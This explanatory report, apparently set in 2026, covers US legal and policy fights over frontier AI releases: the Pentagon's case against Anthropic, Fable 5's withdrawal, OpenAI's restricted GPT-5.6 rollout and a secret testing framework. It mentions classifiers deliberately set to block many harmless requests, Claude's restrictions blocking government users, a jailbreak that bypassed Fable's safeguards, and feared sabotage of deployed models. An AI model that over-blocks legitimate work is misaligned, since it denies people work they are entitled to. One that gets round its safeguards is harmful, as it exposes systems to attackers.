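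Courts may treat dangerous technical information differently. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it. A president trying to stop the release of model weights that could automate cyberattacks would cite this case, but a developer would point out that defenders can use the same weights to find and patch flaws.

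A licensing law could reduce the risk of losing such a case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to act quickly, prove that a film was unprotected and get a prompt court decision. Vagle argued that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment safeguards even while the weights' status is uncertain. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thought that recent rulings had left the federal government only a narrow path to regulate open weights. Both scholars were assessing how courts might rule.

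In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. That ruling binds no other court. A company ordered to delay a hosted model could argue that the order restricts its own choices about what the model will and will not output, or its users' right to receive information. Courts have not decided either argument for a frontier model.

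### Informal pressure

The First Amendment also limits threats that officials make without issuing an order. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had privately told the insurer Lloyd's that she would be lenient about its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

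In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf, though they can criticise and persuade. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's authority over the company, the message's wording and tone, whether the company took it as a threat, and whether it mentioned harmful consequences. The ruling allowed the case to continue, but an appeals court later held that Vullo, the official who was sued, was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

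An official who privately told a developer to take down a critical report or lose a contract would probably violate the *Vullo* rule. The rule would help the developer less if the official demanded a month's early access to a model, because that demand does not obviously suppress speech. A developer told to withhold open weights would have a better argument, but only if publishing them is speech.

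### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to be allowed to sell pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when judging competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that this use would be a taking if the company had submitted the data while the law promised secrecy. Without that promise, the company could not reasonably expect the agency to keep the data to itself.

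Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explained why AI companies are likely to make a Takings Clause argument. Model weights probably cannot be copyrighted because no human writes them, and patents do not cover much of what makes a model good, such as carefully chosen training data. Companies therefore rely on trade secrets, which lose their protection once they become public.

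Courts first ask whether a rule has destroyed all of the property's economic value. If not, they weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable investment plans, and how closely it resembles an ordinary seizure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public, but Musser noted that the two judges in the majority disagreed about which test the law had failed.

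A developer that voluntarily shows the NSA a model under the June 2026 order would find it hard to claim a taking. Whether compulsory access would be a taking is a harder question, especially if the government passed weights or training methods to a "trusted partner" that competed with the developer, which would resemble the use of Monsanto's data to help its rivals. The June order refers to confidentiality and intellectual-property protections, which would help a developer argue that it expected secrecy. The order's clause denying enforceable rights would not defeat a constitutional claim.

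A delay in release is less likely to count as a taking. In a 2002 case about building near Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on development was not automatically a taking. Land loses value more slowly than an AI model, so an AI developer could argue that a delay of a few months used up most of its model's commercial life. But the developer would normally be suing for money, so the delay could stay in force even if it won.

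Musser suggested that lawmakers set up arbitration over compensation, as Congress had for pesticides, so that a court would be less likely to strike down an entire disclosure law. An executive order could not easily set up such a system because only Congress can provide the money. No court has valued a frontier model's weights in a takings case.

### How the Anthropic dispute reached court

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare for about two years. During that time, it granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

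On 26 February 2026, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop them. The next afternoon Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though departments such as the Pentagon would have up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

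The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March. Its author was Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Anthropic and later joined the Super Intelligence Force. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

The Pentagon had used both supplier-exclusion laws. Challenges under the military law, section 3252, go to an ordinary trial court, while those under the 2018 act go straight to a federal appeals court. On 9 March Anthropic therefore sued in the Northern District of California and filed a separate petition with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

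On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency halt to the injunction. Both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

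On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic made under the 2018 act. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military AI supplies during a war, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The interim ruling did not decide whether the designation was lawful. It left this second designation in force while Lin's injunction blocked the first.

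### Two judgments on one dispute

Lin gave her full judgment on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. This account of the D.C. Circuit's ruling draws on *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

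| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law was at issue? | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41, part of the 2018 act |
| Did Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk? | No: it had stated its terms openly, and the law is aimed at covert sabotage | Yes: the Pentagon had "ample support" |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No: it acted over a contract term |
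| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No: it needed notice before the penalty | Yes: it got prompt notice and a chance to object |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the government, 2–1 |

The courts disagreed about what Anthropic could do to the Pentagon's systems. In his memorandum, Michael had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave Lin evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the department tested each new version first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and instead cited the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers pose the same risk, and that Anthropic differed only in having lost the Pentagon's "trust" after criticising it in public.

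The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin had considered similar incidents, including one involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The sabotage theory looks weak on the evidence she described.

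Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps required by section 3252 and the Pentagon's own regulations. He did not explain to Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

But Lin rejected Anthropic's *Youngstown* argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic had not shown that this clearly exceeded the president's background constitutional authority. She instead ruled against Trump's directive because it punished speech without due process. A president may therefore have wide power over what agencies buy and still break the law by using it to punish a critic.

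Lin contrasted the case with a 2026 Ninth Circuit ruling on a Trump executive order about federal employees' unions. The White House had issued hostile talking points with that order, but the unions lost because the order itself contained no retaliatory language and had legitimate national security grounds. Executive Order 14409 is also worded neutrally, which would make it much harder to attack as retaliation than Trump's post about Anthropic.

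Reactions to the two judgments were predictable, as the critics had filed briefs on opposite sides of the case. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses". In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA called the D.C. Circuit's ruling troubling because it widened the conduct that could count as a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein, who had analysed the Defense Production Act threat, also filed a brief for Anthropic.

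The third D.C. Circuit judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over the statutory definition. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the ruling exposed American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a narrower set of threats.

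Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns the September ruling, it remains a precedent in the D.C. Circuit, which could also hear future challenges under the 2018 act.

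The ruling could matter to a developer that sells to the Pentagon and declines to join the voluntary framework. Officials could call a supplier unreliable for withholding early access, and cite the D.C. Circuit's view that refusing a contract term is different from expressing an opinion. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's restrictions affected systems the military already used. No court has decided whether an agency can exclude a developer for refusing to share an unreleased model.

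### Who could sue over a voluntary scheme

Suing over an executive order is usually harder than suing over what an agency does under it. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency", so the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow challenges to a president's own decisions. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), the Court added that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Companies can instead sue the officials who carry out an order, as the steel companies did with Sawyer.

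To sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company must challenge a final agency action, meaning a settled decision with legal consequences. It need not be a formal document. Lin counted Hegseth's post on X as final action because it came from the head of the department and took effect at once. But she found that Anthropic had not proved final action by five of the agencies that moved away from Claude, including the Commerce Department and NASA, so one of its claims failed against them.

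Export controls are exempt from this kind of review, so a company challenging them would have to raise a constitutional claim or argue that the Commerce Department had acted wholly outside its powers. The Supreme Court described the second argument as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

Anyone who sues also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had removed many of the posts for their own reasons.

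Suppose an official hints that a developer's contracts depend on joining the framework, and the developer hands over its next model for 30 days. Because the agency issued no order and the developer agreed, the developer could win a lawsuit only by proving that the hint was a threat, and it would have to accuse an important customer publicly. A hospital that got the model late would have an even weaker case, because the developer chose the release date and the June order gives the hospital no enforceable right.

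Anthropic had a strong reason to sue because it estimated that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A developer facing a month's delay might lose less by accepting it than by entering a long dispute with the White House. Other companies were cautious about joining Anthropic's case. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists no brief from either company itself.

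If one developer sued and won, the ruling might not help the others much. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who are not part of a lawsuit. A court might still set aside an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, but a private phone call may not count as agency action. Journalists or campaigners could sue for the framework's text under public-records law, but the judge would decide only whether the government must release it.

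## Two releases the government restricted in June 2026

In June 2026, before the June order's framework existed, the government restricted the newest models of two companies. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies instead of the public.

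### Fable 5's three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic fitted it with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

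That week researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

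Friday 12 June went roughly like this, in Eastern time:

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, by an official's account.
- At 1 pm, by the account of a source at Anthropic, the government telephoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The source said the caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details.
- At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
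- By about 10 pm users had lost access.

Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, it shut out American customers too.

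Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials had wanted this result all along and used export controls to get it. That is probably right, because they had spent the morning asking for a complete withdrawal.

### The argument over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen the technique expose only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

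The adviser David Sacks gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reported his claim that the jailbreak bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched the flaw. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

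The NSA reviewed Amazon's findings before the government acted, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who did such evaluations, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested Fable's original and later safeguards and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

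Anthropic also tested less capable models, and several found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. Officials could answer that a bypass found within days suggested that others would follow, and that they could not wait to learn how much the next one would expose.

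The jailbreak was probably not the only cause. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that were to get Mythos, and officials had approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, Herrera and Nolan wrote, citing *The Washington Post*. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when asked. Even so, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had already threatened Anthropic with them, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

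### Talks and restoration

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the first round of talks ended two days later without a deal. Tom Brown, a co-founder, then met Lutnick and other officials. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but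 came back first because the government could choose who used it.

Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter, which Reuters had seen, tied the decision to three undertakings by Anthropic:

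- to look for security risks and deal with them before others found them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick also wrote that the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic promised more than this in its own announcement. It said it would give the government access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. It would also lend staff and computing power for government testing and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws. Under the June order, both early access and the clearinghouse are voluntary. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to much of this anyway, but it made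 these promises as the government was lifting an export ban that Lutnick could reimpose.

### The legal basis and a lawsuit

Lutnick cited the 2018 export act's provision on interim controls and a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave his use of this regulation some factual basis, but found no precedent for applying it to every foreign person in every country. That group includes people with no link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian paralegal who uses Fable to summarise contracts.

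The department also had to treat access to a hosted model as an export, which its earlier guidance did not support. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggested that the department might rely on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay found this argument weak, because the bureau has said that theoretical access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

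Anthropic complied with the directive, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged it in court on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its statutory powers. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. As a result, no court decided whether the directive was lawful.

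### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, including at early June meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office then asked the company to limit the release to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Lutnick also advised OpenAI not to launch without approvals from across the government.

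OpenAI released the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to around 20 companies on Friday 26 June. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group at the government's request. It planned to make the models generally available within weeks, and said this kind of process should not become the default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders.

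Politico reported that OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone that day, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*, but the announcement does not include this claim. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) gave a slightly different version, in which OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer.

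OpenAI also had its own security reasons for caution. In its tests, Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. That kept it below the "Cyber Critical" threshold in the company's safety framework. But OpenAI said that benchmarks cannot capture every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. The government's request seems to have made an already cautious launch much narrower.

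During the preview, OpenAI sent customers' names to officials, who gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

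On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the go-ahead, and late that night OpenAI announced that it would launch on Thursday. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (8 July 2026) also quotes a White House official who denied any approval: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had said it received a green light from US government leadership. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

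### The two cases compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | A letter under export-control law, backed by criminal and civil penalties | A request from two White House offices, with no legal force |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Company consent | Would not withdraw the model when asked; complied with the directive under protest | Agreed, but objected publicly to the process |
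| Published reasons | None specific in the letter; Sacks and unnamed officials explained later | General security concerns, reported through a source |

Timing explains much of the difference in disruption. Legion LegalTech had already built a product on Fable 5 when the model became unavailable, while most of OpenAI's customers kept using an older model for two more weeks.

The two cases are harder to compare on consent, because OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after it had seen what happened to Anthropic. It called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", and it may have sincerely believed that but also may have had few alternatives. In July Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

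Kessler was linking two things that are legally separate. Administration officials had done the same in June, when they told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have failed to honor it, since the order puts no duty on developers, and the framework and the NSA's threshold were not due until 1 August. To give the government the full 30 days before 9 June, Anthropic would have had to hand over the models on 10 May, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order. A source close to the company said it had notified officials of the launch several times and they did not object. Anthropic said it had the government's explicit approval.

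The order influenced how officials handled both cases. Lutnick's second letter and OpenAI's announcement both use its term "trusted partners", and OpenAI's month of briefings resembles the 30 days of early access. OpenAI also said it was accepting the limits while it helped the administration develop the framework. But the order doesn't let officials take a model off the market or cap its customers at 20. The department claimed that power under the 2018 export act in Anthropic's case, while the limit in OpenAI's case depended on the company's agreement.

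### A fast response or an arbitrary one

Supporters of the directive can point out that the department acted one day after Jassy's call, while writing a regulation usually takes months. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, so officials had good reason to worry when a major cloud company reported a way around those safeguards. Both restrictions were short, and a few weeks without a new model was a small loss if the danger was real. Anthropic also produced a fix for the reported technique.

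The critics' best point is that nobody had said in advance what would get a model withdrawn. An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos' level would have to go through the administration, but did not say how anyone would measure that level. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which rivalled Mythos at hacking, and met far less resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber as part of its work with security companies and researchers, while Fable was for everyone.

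The directive also went through little formal process. Kessler said it had no interagency review and did not need one, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases.

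Anthropic's history with the administration raised doubts about the government's motives. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, and two days after the models went offline Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that events kept proving him right to throw it out. Transformer could not tell whether officials were acting on safety or trying to crush a company they disliked. Sacks said that anyone who connected the directive to the earlier disputes was wrong. OpenAI's case gives him some support, since the government restricted that company too and had no such quarrel with it. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if a jailbreak-proof model proved impossible, the solution might simply be an "attitude fix" at Anthropic, which is not a standard a company can test its model against before launch.

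The two cases show that the government could get a hosted American model switched off worldwide within five hours of sending a letter, and could delay another with a request, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so. Both happened between the signing of the order and the deadline for the framework, and both involved models with unusually strong hacking abilities. The first case also very likely influenced how OpenAI behaved in the second. Restricted launches make headlines, but models that officials examine and leave alone may get no attention, and working out the government's usual practice would require knowing about those models too.

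## The unpublished framework and whether it is licensing in practice

On 3 August 2026 a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework for testing frontier models "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The June order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to see details. The official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

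### What companies saw and what leaked

White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller firms among those present. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft in late July and sent in edits, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

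The fullest account of the terms comes from Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, who drew on press reports and a person familiar with the briefing:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and presents a national security risk.
- A developer can hand such a model to the government for up to 30 days before release, and should submit a version as close to launch-ready as possible.
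- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail.

Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If the leaked definition is accurate, it also differs from the order, which covers models based on their hacking abilities. "National security risk" could include much more than hacking.

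Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would seriously restrict a company that uses its unreleased models internally. But it could also mean government employees, which would fit the order's instruction to guard against insider risk.

Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework, although Axios' sources said participants discussed them at the meeting. The government could test the weights before the developer published them, so there is no technical reason to leave these models out. The exclusion spares developers of open models a possible delay, but some told Nolan it could hurt them if customers came to prefer "government-approved" closed models. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

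Outsiders know even less about how releases have gone since August. OpenAI had released a new model, Astra, by early September, and Semafor reported that this added to the pressure on the White House to publish the framework. Officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited *The Wall Street Journal*. The best evidence since then comes from a lawsuit.

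### The public-records lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to federal agencies' records unless one of nine exemptions applies. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy used it to ask four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also sought the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, and asked for expedited processing.

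The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because it had few people to search for the records. The White House science office asked the group to send its request another way. The export-control bureau and the Treasury did not reply within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to speed up a request.

Protect Democracy sued all four in a federal court in Washington on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) described "a secret de facto regulatory regime" and argued that the records would soon be out of date because developers release new models every few weeks or months. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month.

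The science office produced 132 pages in mid-September, with nearly all the text blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the clearinghouse terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer sought lists of the participating companies.

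The cyber director's office answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that this came despite the September agreement. Protect Democracy posted the letter with the government's index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the entries:

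| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, cited as the record on legal authority | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 4, for confidential business information, is probably the government's strongest claim. Officials said the partners' names came from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Publishing the names could also show hackers which organisations had access to a powerful model.

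The claims over the framework itself look weaker. Exemption 1 covers classified information, but the official who spoke in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or somebody may have classified the document later, which the rules allow under certain conditions. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which mainly protects what companies tell the government about cyber threats, so it is hard to see how the Act covers a document that officials wrote.

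Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president, which suits a draft order. But the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that the exemption does not let an agency hide the policies it applies. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), it held that the exemption does not cover exchanges with outsiders pursuing their own interests, and officials took companies through this framework at a meeting. The government could still win on Exemption 1 alone, because judges rarely second-guess a decision to classify. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of the exemptions by 6 November.

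### What the index can prove

Lawyers call such a list a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case that required agencies to justify each document they withhold. The agency writes the descriptions, but a judge can check them against the documents in private, so the index is good evidence that a record exists and of roughly what kind it is.

The index supports the White House's statement that it met the deadline, since the framework is dated the previous day. It also shows that officials were clearing trusted partners before the framework existed. The earliest message is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its approved customers. One of the 28 records is a Commerce Department letter, possibly the one of 26 June that restored Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The latest message is from 17 September, almost seven weeks after the framework's date, so clearing partners was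 more than an improvised response to the June disputes.

The number 28 counts messages, many of which could concern a single model. The index does not show whether officials rejected any name a company proposed, or whether a company could have gone ahead without an answer. It also does not list the participating companies, but this is not evidence of anything because Protect Democracy had stopped asking for them.

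The entry on legal authority is more awkward for the government. When asked for records identifying the legal basis of two programmes, four agencies produced only a draft order that predates both. The draft dates from three days after the cancelled signing ceremony and includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Other legal analysis may still exist. The order directed the NSA and CISA to design the framework with the Treasury, but neither is a defendant, and nor is the Justice Department. Any of the three could hold a memorandum that this search did not cover. The same gap might explain why the index lists no terms for taking part in the clearinghouse.

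### The licensing charge and the administration's reply

Critics called the system licensing before the framework was finished. Lee (2026) wrote in late June, in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, that the restriction on GPT-5.6 showed Anthropic was not a special case.

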